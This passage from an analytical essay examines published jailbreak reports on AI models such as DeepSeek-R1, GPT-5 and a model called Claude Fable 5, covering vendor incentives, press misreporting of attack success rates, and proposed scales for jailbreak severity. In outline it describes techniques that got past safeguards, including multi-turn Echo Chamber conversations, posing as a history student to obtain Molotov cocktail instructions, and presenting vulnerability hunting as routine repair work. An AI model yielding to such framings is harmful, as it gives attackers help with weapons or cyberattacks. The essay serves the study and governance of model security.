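The same explanation fits the GPT-5 reports. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI tested GPT-5 with OpenAI and found its new safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse stronger than those of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. NeuralTrust and Tenable got GPT-5 to give instructions for a Molotov cocktail, which is probably not among the subjects it guards most heavily. GPT-5 could therefore have been harder than o3 to misuse for biological weapons even though it was easy to jailbreak for Molotov cocktails.

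A lone researcher claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5's filters within 48 hours of its release in June 2026, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in July. Both can be true, because one successful conversation doesn't amount to a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic had also added new guardrails to the model in the meantime.

OpenAI tested GPT-5 with StrongREJECT, and its system card for GPT-6 Astra treats static and multi-turn jailbreaks separately. But developers usually compare a new model with their own previous one, as FAR.AI complains in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Such a comparison can show that a model has improved, but not that it is safer than a competitor's.

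### Whether GPT-5 was weaker than GPT-4o

None of these tests confirms or refutes SPLX's finding that GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o. FAR.AI compared GPT-5 with o3, and CAISI didn't test GPT-4o. Both also focused on serious misuse, while SPLX's overall scores include whether a company's assistant stays on topic.

CAISI's result makes it harder to believe that most attacks on GPT-5 succeeded. GPT-5 was one of the American models that together answered 8% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak. SPLX had given GPT-5 a raw safety score of 13.57 out of 100. Both results could be right if SPLX's attacks were stronger, or if CAISI reached GPT-5 through a service with filters. To find out whether GPT-5 was less safe than GPT-4o, an independent tester would have to run the same attacks on both models with the same system prompt and filters.

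### What FAR.AI and the UK institute stand to gain

FAR.AI has no guardrail product to sell, but alarming results about weak safeguards help it raise money and promote its policies. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, it announced that it had raised more than $30 million to work on the problems it finds. It suggests that governments could require the AI they buy to meet its Minimal Standard, a list of attacks that a model should withstand. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, also wants a formal system for reporting jailbreaks to developers, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue for in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

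FAR.AI also works with some of the companies it ranks, which could raise doubts about its independence. It helped to test GPT-5 and later placed another OpenAI model near the top of its leaderboard. But Google also made fixes after FAR.AI reported problems to it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still did badly. The choice of attacks could affect the rankings more than these ties do. FAR.AI built its standard around defences that some developers already use, and it cites Anthropic and OpenAI as examples, so their models were likely to do well.

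The UK institute depends on cooperation too. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes working with OpenAI on GPT-5 and with Anthropic on its filters, reporting attacks and helping to fix the weaknesses they exposed. This probably does more for safety than publishing a jailbreak on launch day. But Davies gives attack times without naming the models, so a company choosing between them can't tell which took 30 minutes to break and which took five hours.

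## The reports as marketing, and what the press made of them

Security vendors, unlike FAR.AI, sell fixes for the weaknesses they find. In the best-known reports on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, each firm recommends the kind of product it sells. Journalists passed on the findings, but several misreported what the firms had tested or how badly the other models had done.

### What each firm was selling

The table compares the advice in four reports with each publisher's products. The last column shows whether the firm tested its remedy against its own attack.

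| Publisher and model | What readers are told to get | Matching product | Test of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco on DeepSeek-R1 | Third-party guardrails | AI Defense | None reported |
| SPLX on GPT-5 | Prompt hardening, red teaming and a "runtime protection layer" | One product for each | Hardening only |
| Tenable on GPT-5 | Control over the AI tools a company uses | AI Exposure | None reported |
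| NeuralTrust on GPT-5 | Red teaming and an AI gateway | Both | None reported |

Of these vendors, SPLX matches its advice to its products most closely. Its GPT-5 post ends with a list of recommendations for companies, a list of SPLX products that carry them out, and an offer of a free red-team scan. Even the subtitle makes a case for buying something, by claiming the results show "how much alignment depends on infrastructure".

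Tenable's finding is less closely tied to its product. After describing the Molotov conversation, Tenable warns that "your employees may already be using the model" and calls products like AI Exposure "vitally important". A company may well want to know which AI tools its staff use, but Tenable doesn't explain how knowing this would have stopped a user who asked GPT-5 four questions while posing as a history student.

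Jordà at least recommends a defence aimed at the attack. Jordà argues that filters checking single messages for keywords or bad intent will miss an attack spread over a conversation, so companies need defences that follow the whole exchange. This is sensible, but Jordà doesn't report testing NeuralTrust's gateway on the same conversation.

A successful attack shows that a model is vulnerable. To show that its own product helps, a vendor would have to repeat the attack with the product in place. Only SPLX did anything like this. Its results for GPT-5 were mixed, and it didn't test the guardrail product that it called indispensable.

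Cisco used its DeepSeek result to sell the test as well as the remedy. In the original post, Singer and colleagues mention twice that their method resembles the one in AI Defense. Seven months later, in a sales brochure for the product, Cisco (2025) describes "one model, DeepSeek, failing 100% of our tests" and adds that the low cost of the assessment demonstrates "an effective way to identify AI vulnerabilities". An attack success rate depends on both the model and the attack, so the same result can be used to warn about DeepSeek and to advertise Cisco's algorithm.

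The brochure gives no sample size, so a buyer can't tell that "our tests" were 50 requests. It does reprint the chart of all six models' rates, including 86% for GPT-4o. Press reports disagreed on whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate was 26% or 36%, and the chart shows it was 36%.

### Why Cisco tested R1

Singer and colleagues say openly that they picked R1 because it was in the headlines and because "there hasn't been much discussion about this model's security".

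Their claim about the lack of discussion was already out of date. KELA had published its jailbreaks of R1 on 27 January, the day DeepSeek upset the stock markets. Fortune (2025) covered them two days later and quoted KELA's warning that R1 was "significantly more vulnerable" than ChatGPT.

Vendors can have a good reason besides publicity for testing a model that is in the news. Many companies are thinking of using it, so a security report on it will help more people than a report on an obscure model. But choosing models this way makes vendors' reports a poor guide to which models are weakest, because a model that attracts little attention may get no report at all.

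### Whether the reports brought in money

Both start-ups behind the most quoted GPT-5 reports have done well since. On 3 November 2025, less than three months after SPLX's post, Zscaler (2025) announced that it had bought the company. The firms didn't disclose the price, according to CyberScoop's *Zscaler adds more AI to its offerings with Splx acquisition*. In June 2026, NeuralTrust (2026) announced that it had raised $20 million, which it describes as the largest seed round (an early round of investment) for a cybersecurity company in the EU.

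There is little evidence that the jailbreaks contributed to Zscaler's purchase of SPLX. Zscaler says it bought SPLX for its technology, including more than 5,000 simulated attacks and tools for finding the AI systems that a company runs. It doesn't mention GPT-5 or any launch-week report. Zscaler had also recently bought Red Canary, a company that manages security threats, so it was already expanding. Negotiations over a sale can take months, so these may have started before GPT-5 came out.

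NeuralTrust's announcement offers slightly more support, citing the Echo Chamber jailbreak as an example of research that "continues to define the field". The company clearly thinks the technique impresses people. However, the lead investor, Alexander Meyer-Scharenberg of Alstin Capital, credits the product and the team's understanding of the problem. The Next Web's *NeuralTrust raised $20M to police the AI agents companies can’t even count* instead points to the company's location, because European banks and governments may want a supplier that isn't American.

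Investors don't usually say in press releases that headlines influenced them, so their silence doesn't rule out an effect. Measuring one would require comparing these firms with similar AI security start-ups that don't publish launch-week reports. The R1 result can't have prompted Cisco to buy Robust Intelligence, because that deal came earlier, in 2024.

### What research on older threat reports found

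Security firms were using free reports as advertising long before they tested chatbots. *A tale of two cybers*, by Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, covers 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, 629 by security firms and 71 by independent research centres. It calls the firms' reports "primarily marketing instruments". A typical one describes a threat and then a product that deals with it, much as SPLX's GPT-5 post does.

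Security firms give their research away to prove their skill, because customers can't easily measure how well a firm protects them. If a firm's staff can analyze a sophisticated attack on a famous victim, a customer may assume that they can also defend an ordinary business. This gives firms a reason to write about attacks that use a new technique or affect somebody important. Maschmeyer and colleagues found that few commercial reports discussed attacks on civil society groups, which usually can't afford the firms' services.

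They distinguish this selection bias from exaggeration within a report. Even if every report were accurate, a reader who relied on all of them would still get a distorted picture of who is being attacked.

The same reasoning applies quite well to launch-week reports. GPT-5 was a famous target, and NeuralTrust had a new technique with a memorable name. A firm that spent a day failing to break GPT-5 would have had much less to advertise. SPLX did publish some favourable verdicts, calling Grok 4 "fully enterprise-ready" and GLM-4.5 "suitable for enterprise deployment", but both apply to the models with prompts that SPLX had hardened.

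Independent testers with enough time and money can correct vendors' reports on AI models far more easily than scholars of hacking can correct their reports on break-ins. Outsiders often can't see the evidence when a security firm investigates a break-in, but anyone with an account can test GPT-5, and anyone with enough computing power can download R1 and attack it.

*Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media* describes a "double bias" in which security firms choose which hacking operations to report and news outlets then choose among the firms' reports. Its researchers expected operations attributed to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea to get extra coverage, but found no significant correlation. This provides little direct evidence about AI models, but it is a reason not to assume that the press covered R1's jailbreaks only because DeepSeek is Chinese, especially as R1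 was already one of the biggest technology stories of the month.

### How the DeepSeek result changed in the retelling

Cisco's algorithm succeeded on 100% of requests against R1, 96% against Llama 3.1 and 86% against GPT-4o. Much of the coverage kept the first number and lost one or both of the others:

- Dyos, in Fortune, compared R1 only with o1-preview, which had the lowest rate of the six models, 26%.
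- Gizmodo included Llama's 96% but not GPT-4o's 86%, and called R1 the least secure mainstream model to have gone through this type of test.
- Techzine wrote that chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had robust guardrails by contrast, although the algorithm had beaten GPT-4o on 43 of 50 requests.
- The Washington think tank CSIS read the chart backwards. In CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, GPT-4o "blocked 86 percent" of the attacks and Gemini 64%. Those are the shares that succeeded, so the models had blocked 14% and 36%.

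CSIS's mistake was the most serious because its readers include people who work on policy. The reversed chart shows R1 blocking nothing and a leading American model blocking nearly everything, which would be a strong reason to treat DeepSeek as a special case. But R1 and GPT-4o both fail most of the time, according to the correct figures.

Cisco shares the blame for this. Singer and colleagues exaggerate the contrast with other leading models and name only o1 when they describe the results in the text. The rates for Llama and GPT-4o appear only in the chart, where a journalist could easily miss them. One reader noticed them and commented under the post that Llama and GPT-4o "don't fare much better". Another asked for a section on limitations, which Cisco did not add until its 2026 study.

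Coverage also misdescribed Cisco's test. Cisco's researchers took 50 harmful requests and used an algorithm to search for a way to get each one answered. Dyos described these as 50 common jailbreak prompts, and Gizmodo as "50 separate attacks". 9to5Mac's *DeepSeek will help you make a bomb and hack government databases* credited the test to a different firm, Adversa AI, which it said had tried "50 different jailbreak techniques" and succeeded with all of them.

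9to5Mac seems to have merged two studies when it attributed the number 50 to Adversa. It cites Wired for the number, but the Wired passage it quotes gives Cisco's figures of 50 malicious prompts and a "100 percent attack success rate". Adversa had run a separate test of several techniques. Yanko Design's *DeepSeek Will Teach You Bomb-Making At Home* then repeated the claim about Adversa, citing 9to5Mac.

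This error matters more than a wrong name usually would. If 50 different techniques had all worked, practically any known jailbreak would break R1. Cisco showed only that one adaptable algorithm eventually succeeded on each request. A reader of both Fortune and 9to5Mac would also think that two firms had independently scored 50 out of 50, when there was only one such test.

Accurate coverage was possible on the same deadline. SecurityWeek named all six models, explained that Cisco had run an algorithm on 50 HarmBench prompts, and gave the range of the other models' rates, although it too wrote as if every attempt had worked. Gizmodo omitted details but distinguished Cisco's test from Adversa's.

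### "Nearly unusable" and 97% against 55%

SPLX's most quoted sentence about GPT-5 begins with "GPT-5's raw model", meaning the model with no system prompt. SecurityWeek kept those words in its article but left them out of the headline, where it wrote that red teams "Warn It's 'Nearly Unusable' for Enterprise". Few companies would deploy a model without a system prompt, so omitting "raw" turns a warning about an unusual set-up into one about the product. Security Boulevard handled it better by explaining in the same sentence that the raw configuration has no system prompt.

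SecurityWeek also quoted NeuralTrust as saying it had broken GPT-5 "in controlled trials". Jordà's post describes one objective, tested by hand, with qualitative results, whereas "controlled trials" sounds like an experiment with a comparison group and a count of failures.

*AI Social Engineering*, an article on United Nations University's website, makes several errors with SPLX's overall scores. It subtracts each score from 100 and presents the result as a failure rate, so that GPT-5 "failed" 89% of tests with no prompt, 43% with a basic one and 45% with a hardened one. It then reports that GPT-4o achieved 97% safety with a hardened prompt, against 55% for GPT-5. SPLX weights its scores by risk, so none of these figures is a share of tests. The 97 and 55 also partly reflect behavior that has little to do with safety, such as whether an assistant promotes a competitor.

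The article says that GPT-5 failed 43% of the business alignment tests with the basic prompt. SPLX's score in that category was 43.06, and a higher score is better. The article's own method, subtracting the score from 100, gives a failure rate of 57%. The writer either forgot to subtract or copied the 43% from the overall result. The article also lists refusing legitimate business tasks as a possible failure, but SPLX was testing whether the model would turn down tasks outside its job.

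Some of the confusion started with SPLX. The article describes the basic prompt as "standard ChatGPT safety", which is wrong if SPLX wrote the prompt, but SPLX's post had called it OpenAI's. The writer also noticed that GPT-5's overall result was slightly worse with the hardened prompt than with the basic one, a finding SPLX had played down.

Tenable's finding spread differently, through sites that published its announcement almost unchanged. KBI.Media ran the text, and SMEStreet, a business site, ran nearly the same words under the byline "Edit Desk". SME Channels also kept the product pitch but changed "vitally important" to "important". A reader who searches for the story will find several articles that all come from Tenable, although they seem to confirm each other. The number of articles about a jailbreak therefore doesn't show how many people have checked it.

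### An average compared with a worst case

VentureBeat made a subtler mistake with Cisco's later study of eight open-weight models. The article's headline compares the average result for single attacks with the result for persistent attacks on the worst model, Mistral Large-2. The text repeats this comparison with the claim that success rates "climb from 13% to 92%". The table gives the fair comparisons.

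| | Single prompts blocked | Multi-turn attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 87% | 36% |
| Mistral Large-2 | 78% | 7% |
| VentureBeat's headline | 87% | 8% |

Either of the first two rows would have made a striking story. On average, the attacks succeeded about five times as often in conversations, and VentureBeat quotes that average further down in its article. But the headline mixes figures, which turns an average drop of 51 points into one of 79. That is more than the largest drop for any single model, which was 73 points for Qwen3-32B.

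VentureBeat also misread one of Mistral's figures. It says the model's multi-turn rate was "up 21.97%" from its single-turn rate, but 21.97% was the single-turn rate, and the increase was about 71 points.

The article also repeats Cisco's sales message. VentureBeat interviewed only DJ Sampath, a senior vice-president at Cisco, who tells companies to put guardrails around open-weight models and to stop waiting for AI to settle down: "Pick a partner and start doubling down." VentureBeat does point out that Cisco releases its own open-weight model, so the company wasn't only criticising its competitors.

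### How public bodies used the reports

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI news and labels each event an "incident" if AI has led to harm, or a "hazard" if it plausibly could. The OECD's *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* labels NeuralTrust's demonstration an incident.

"Hazard" would fit better, because NeuralTrust removed the instructions before it published the conversation, and nobody is known to have made a Molotov cocktail as a result. According to the monitor's explanation, people or property would be harmed only "if the instructions are acted upon", but the monitor counts the text itself as harm. The monitor chose "hazard" in the OECD's *EU Bans Chinese AI Chatbot DeepSeek Over Censorship and Data Security Concerns* (2025) because the harm there was only plausible.

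An AI system wrote both explanations, and the OECD warns that the monitor's entries don't represent its official views. The label could still mislead anyone who uses the database to count how often AI causes harm, because a vendor's test would add to the total.

Cisco's 100% figure, which came from a test of 50 requests, doesn't seem to have influenced lawmakers much. Officials had plenty of other reasons to worry about DeepSeek. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) calls the company a serious threat to US national security, but leads with concerns about user data, propaganda and the material DeepSeek used for training. TechRepublic reported that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, ran its own jailbreaks as part of an evaluation that covered 19 benchmarks.

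### What the vendors can say in their defence

The vendors' commercial motive is a better reason to doubt their choice of comparisons and remedies than to doubt that their jailbreaks worked. Cisco wanted to sell guardrails when it reported that R1 blocked none of its attacks, but CAISI, which sells no guardrails, later got harmful answers from an updated R1 94% of the time.

Vendors are also quick. Cisco published 11 days after R1's release, while CAISI took more than eight months. Companies deciding whether to offer R1 couldn't wait that long. A reader commented under Cisco's post that Nvidia and Amazon's cloud service were already offering it to their customers. A company about to offer R1 to the public needed to know that week that it should add a filter, even if nobody could yet say exactly how R1 compared with GPT-4o. Government testers can work faster than CAISI did with R1, as they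 showed with Kimi K3, but they don't cover every model.

Maschmeyer and colleagues strongly criticize commercial threat reports but accept that the reports do some good. Firms publish them to win customers, yet people who never buy anything can use the information to protect themselves.

### Antivirus testing as a precedent

The antivirus industry has already faced tests that also served as advertising. In 2008, antivirus companies and testers founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization. Testers who follow its voluntary standard announce their plans in advance, disclose conflicts of interest and let the companies whose products they test comment on the results.

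With AI models, the security firms are now the testers and the developers are tested, but similar rules could work. A firm could state in its launch-week report which of its products the report promotes, whether it tested that product against the same attack, and how the model's developer replied. The developer wouldn't need a veto, and giving it a day to respond would hardly delay the warning.

Vendors can often announce their plan in advance, even for a brand-new model, because they have their attacks ready before the release. SPLX ran roughly the same tests on four models within a month, so it could have published its scoring weights and the score a model needed to count as ready for business use before it tested any of them. SPLX would then have found it much harder to call GPT-5 "enterprise-grade" after rejecting Kimi K2, which had scored higher in all three categories that SPLX published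 for both.

A voluntary standard only works if firms have a reason to follow it, and a start-up that wants headlines may do better by ignoring it. Journalists could change that by asking how many attempts a firm made and how it tested the other models before they print the percentage it reports.

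## The Amazon report on Claude Fable 5 and the severity of jailbreaks

A jailbreak that Amazon found in Claude Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls on the model in June 2026, three days after its release. The finding influenced officials far more than Cisco's DeepSeek result did. Amazon is a cloud company, Anthropic's partner and a major investor in the company, not a start-up that sells guardrails. The case still belongs with the launch-week reports because officials acted on a quick jailbreak before anyone had settled how serious it was.

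### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block apparent requests for help with a cyberattack.

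Amazon's researchers got past these safeguards by presenting a search for security flaws as routine repair work. Amazon called administration officials about it on Thursday evening, and at least five other companies had done the same by Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote the next day that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Outsiders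 can't tell how much warning Anthropic had without a record of the calls.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the US or working at Anthropic. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening. Teiss reported that the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law about exports of emerging technology. The department had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

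The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. The model had been offline for nearly three weeks, slightly longer than the two weeks given in The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision hadn't gone through an interagency review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026). The government may have acted legally, but it had no settled procedure for judging a jailbreak beforehand.

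### What the two sides disputed

Anthropic didn't deny that the technique worked. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the day of the order, the company argued that the technique had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It also warned that recalling models over findings like this would stop nearly all releases of new frontier models.

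Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and largely agreed. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code that they had planted flaws in. They also had to do several steps by hand after the model answered. She considers this ordinary defensive work and says it was not a guardrail bypass.

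Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer, which is a reason for some caution. But Moussouris told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic wasn't paying for the review (quoted in Willison, 2026), and also sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". That might explain why officials distrusted the review, but it doesn't affect whether the review was right.

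*‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter, organized by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, describes Anthropic's Mythos-class models as very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris seems to have been the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, so the letter is evidence of what professionals thought AI could already do, but it doesn't independently confirm what the report contained. Anthropic disagrees with part of the letter, since it describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

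Amazon has said very little. A spokesperson told Axios that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Kahn found it unclear why Amazon had tested Fable's safeguards or when it first told Anthropic. Amazon's commercial motive is hard to guess because it has invested in Anthropic and offers Claude through its cloud service, but also develops the competing Nova models.

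The government's best argument is that a jailbreak might unlock more than Amazon's test showed. An official told Axios that the administration didn't see other models as national security threats because they weren't as capable as Mythos. Fable 5 is Mythos with safeguards added. If simply rewording a request gets past those safeguards, a reasonable official might worry about much more than the few flaws in Amazon's test. A weaker model may give the same answers, but it lacks the stronger abilities an attacker might reach by jailbreaking Fable 5.

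### The comparison with weaker models

After the order, Anthropic gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report. The table shows which models it names as matching Fable 5.

| What Fable 5 did in Amazon's test | Other models that could do the same |
|---|---|
| Identified several software vulnerabilities | "Many", including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |
| Wrote code showing how to exploit one of them | Every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |

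Anthropic says only that the small Haiku model could write the one demonstration, not that it found the vulnerabilities. Some coverage, such as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, credits Haiku with both.

These results are strong evidence that an attacker could have got elsewhere whatever Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5. Kimi K2.7 matters most, because it comes from a Chinese company that US export controls don't reach. But Anthropic ran the comparison while its best product was off the market, and it doesn't report how many vulnerabilities there were, how many tries each model needed or how it prompted them. It also tested only what was in Amazon's report, though other companies had called the government too.

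The comparison doesn't fully answer the government's worry either. The flaws in Amazon's test were public or planted, and may have been so easy to find that a weak model would do as well as a strong one. A better test, which Anthropic doesn't report, would use flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't. If the jailbreak got Fable 5 to find those, it would have unlocked a capability that attackers couldn't get from other models. If Fable 5 still refused or failed, the government would have had much less reason to act.

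The government has done little to clarify how serious the jailbreak was. When the government lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That could mean officials considered the jailbreak minor or were satisfied with the repair.

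As a fix, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It admits that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, but doesn't say how many. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behavior would make the model worse for defenders, and titled a follow-up post *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities, so the fix may have inconvenienced defenders without keeping much from attackers.

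### What a jailbreak adds to existing tools

Launch-week reports usually compare a harmful answer with a refusal, which shows whether the safeguards failed. To judge the danger, a tester also needs to compare the answer with what an attacker could get from a search engine, a textbook or another model.

In the example of the model that must never name the murderer in a detective novel, suppose a tester gets it to give away two endings. One is from a famous novel and can be found in any encyclopedia. The other is from an unpublished manuscript that the author shared only with the model's developer. Both count equally toward the attack success rate, although the user learns something new only from the second. A better judge wouldn't fix this, because the answer about the famous novel can be fully specific and correct.

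The control is easy to run for software flaws, because a tester can give the same code to a few older models, as Anthropic did. It would be much harder for AIM Intelligence's claims about smallpox, because an expert would have to check the answers for accuracy and also compare them with published science.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. Its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", so that fewer dangerous ones slip through. For Fable 5 it made this margin much larger than for any earlier model. It then distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak:

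- A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request inside the safety margin, or sometimes to an ambiguous one, but doesn't reach the behavior that the safeguards mainly exist to prevent.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behavior. Anthropic usually rates its severity as low to moderate, because the attacker can't do much else with it.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior.

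Anthropic considers every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June to be minor, including Amazon's.

A wide safety margin makes it easier for outsiders to announce a jailbreak. If Fable 5 refuses a question about a known flaw and then answers a reworded version, it has been jailbroken. If Opus 4.8 answers the original question straight away, the user gets the same information without a jailbreak. A count of jailbreaks can therefore make the more cautious model look worse.

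A finding by the UK AI Security Institute may have been more serious than Amazon's. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, Anthropic's model card for Fable 5 disclosed that the institute had built a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. CNAS doesn't say how many kinds of request the jailbreak worked on. Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and FAR.AI's search in July didn't find one either.

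### Four criteria for severity

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced that it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a way to score jailbreaks. The first two of the draft's four criteria concern what the attacker gains, and the other two concern how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
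| Breadth | It works on one narrow target | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already public |

In a follow-up post, Anthropic turned these criteria into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with five levels, from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on each criterion, adds the scores and converts the total to a level. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

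The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software; the flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could find it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Capability gain also falls if many of the model's answers are wrong and an expert has to pick out the good ones. This part of the draft fits the Amazon case well, because the researchers had to do some of the work themselves. Zvi similarly argues in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that an attacker who still has to find the weakness and build the exploit has gained little over using Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

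Adding the scores can give very different jailbreaks the same total. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 4. A public, easy jailbreak that adds only slightly to what attackers can already do might score 1 for gain, 1 for breadth, 4 for ease and 4 for discoverability, a total of 10. A secret technique that takes great skill but gives experts powerful new help with many kinds of attack might score 4, 4, 1 and 1, which is also 10. Most people would worry far more about the second, especially if a hostile government had found it.

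An assessor can correct for this by raising the level, for example when a single output is dangerous enough on its own or when no quick fix exists. But the draft doesn't let anyone lower a level, so assessors can't correct a score that overstates the danger.

### Scoring a Molotov-cocktail demonstration

The draft covers only cyberattacks, but readers can apply its criteria to NeuralTrust's and Tenable's reports on getting GPT-5 to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail.

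| Criterion | What the GPT-5 reports show | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The instructions are widely available | Zero, so scoring stops |
| Breadth | One goal in each report | Zero or low |
| Ease of weaponization | Three or four messages, with failed attempts not counted | Probably high |
| Discoverability | Both firms used variants of published techniques | High |

The result is CJS-0, even if asking GPT-5 saved a novice a little time.

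The last two criteria would have raised the total if not for the rule about zero gain. Launch-week headlines also tend to emphasize these criteria. "Jailbroken within 24 hours," for example, describes how easily an attack worked but not what it produced, a difference the scale would have made clear.

The rating applies to the demonstration, and the technique behind it could deserve a higher rating. If the same kind of conversation got GPT-5 to give accurate help with a nerve agent, the capability gain might be large. Under the zero-gain rule, Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0 if weaker models really could do everything in the report.

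A low rating doesn't mean that a company can ignore the jailbreak. A toy shop whose AI assistant explained how to make a Molotov cocktail would have a serious problem even if the same recipe were easy to find online. Resilient Cyber similarly criticizes the four criteria for leaving out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an AI agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

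### Who should do the grading

As of late November 2026, Anthropic still called the scale an early draft on its page, and no other developer seems to have announced using it. Critics have mostly accepted the idea of a shared scale but objected to who would control it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the draft and want other developers to help extend it to more catastrophic risks. But they point out that developers currently grade jailbreaks of their own models, often by unpublished rules, and have a reason to understate severity because a serious jailbreak damages their reputation. They add that developers listen to FAR.AI's reports but dispute how severe the findings are.

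Their concern applies to this draft too. Anthropic proposed the scale just after losing its best product for nearly three weeks, and capability gain, the criterion that can end the scoring by itself, is the argument it had used in its own defense. The criterion is sensible, but it leaves a developer plenty of room to choose a favorable comparison. If several rival models are easy to jailbreak, for instance, a developer could argue that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing. If every developer argued this, none would have to fix anything.

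Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest two remedies. In the short term, developers would publish their grading rules and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. If a developer overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision, which would appear in published statistics. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them and tell every affected developer at once.

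Resilient Cyber would prefer that the scale belong to an industry body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance. It compares a scale owned by AI developers to software companies scoring their own flaws. Its author helped found OWASP's competing system for scoring weaknesses in AI, so this advice isn't disinterested either. The article also warns that companies relied too heavily on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard 0-to-10 rating for software flaws, which doesn't measure whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. A jailbreak scale could have the same weakness.

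CNAS would instead have CAISI and the National Security Agency do the assessment. Three of its four criteria roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, "depth", is whether a jailbreak works for one message, a conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. CNAS also wants the assessors to reproduce each attack and try it on other models, which would add the missing control to the procedure.

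Government assessors wouldn't share a developer's wish to protect its product, but the Fable 5 order shows that officials can act before an assessment is complete. Officials may also have political reasons to treat one company more harshly than another. In June, the White House and Anthropic were working on a framework for rating security flaws in new models and guiding government intervention, according to Politico's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026).

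By August, the White House had introduced a voluntary, classified system for testing models before release (Campus Technology, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Participating developers can give government evaluators access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. This could catch some jailbreaks early. But Anthropic had already worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and they still disagreed about how serious Amazon's finding was.
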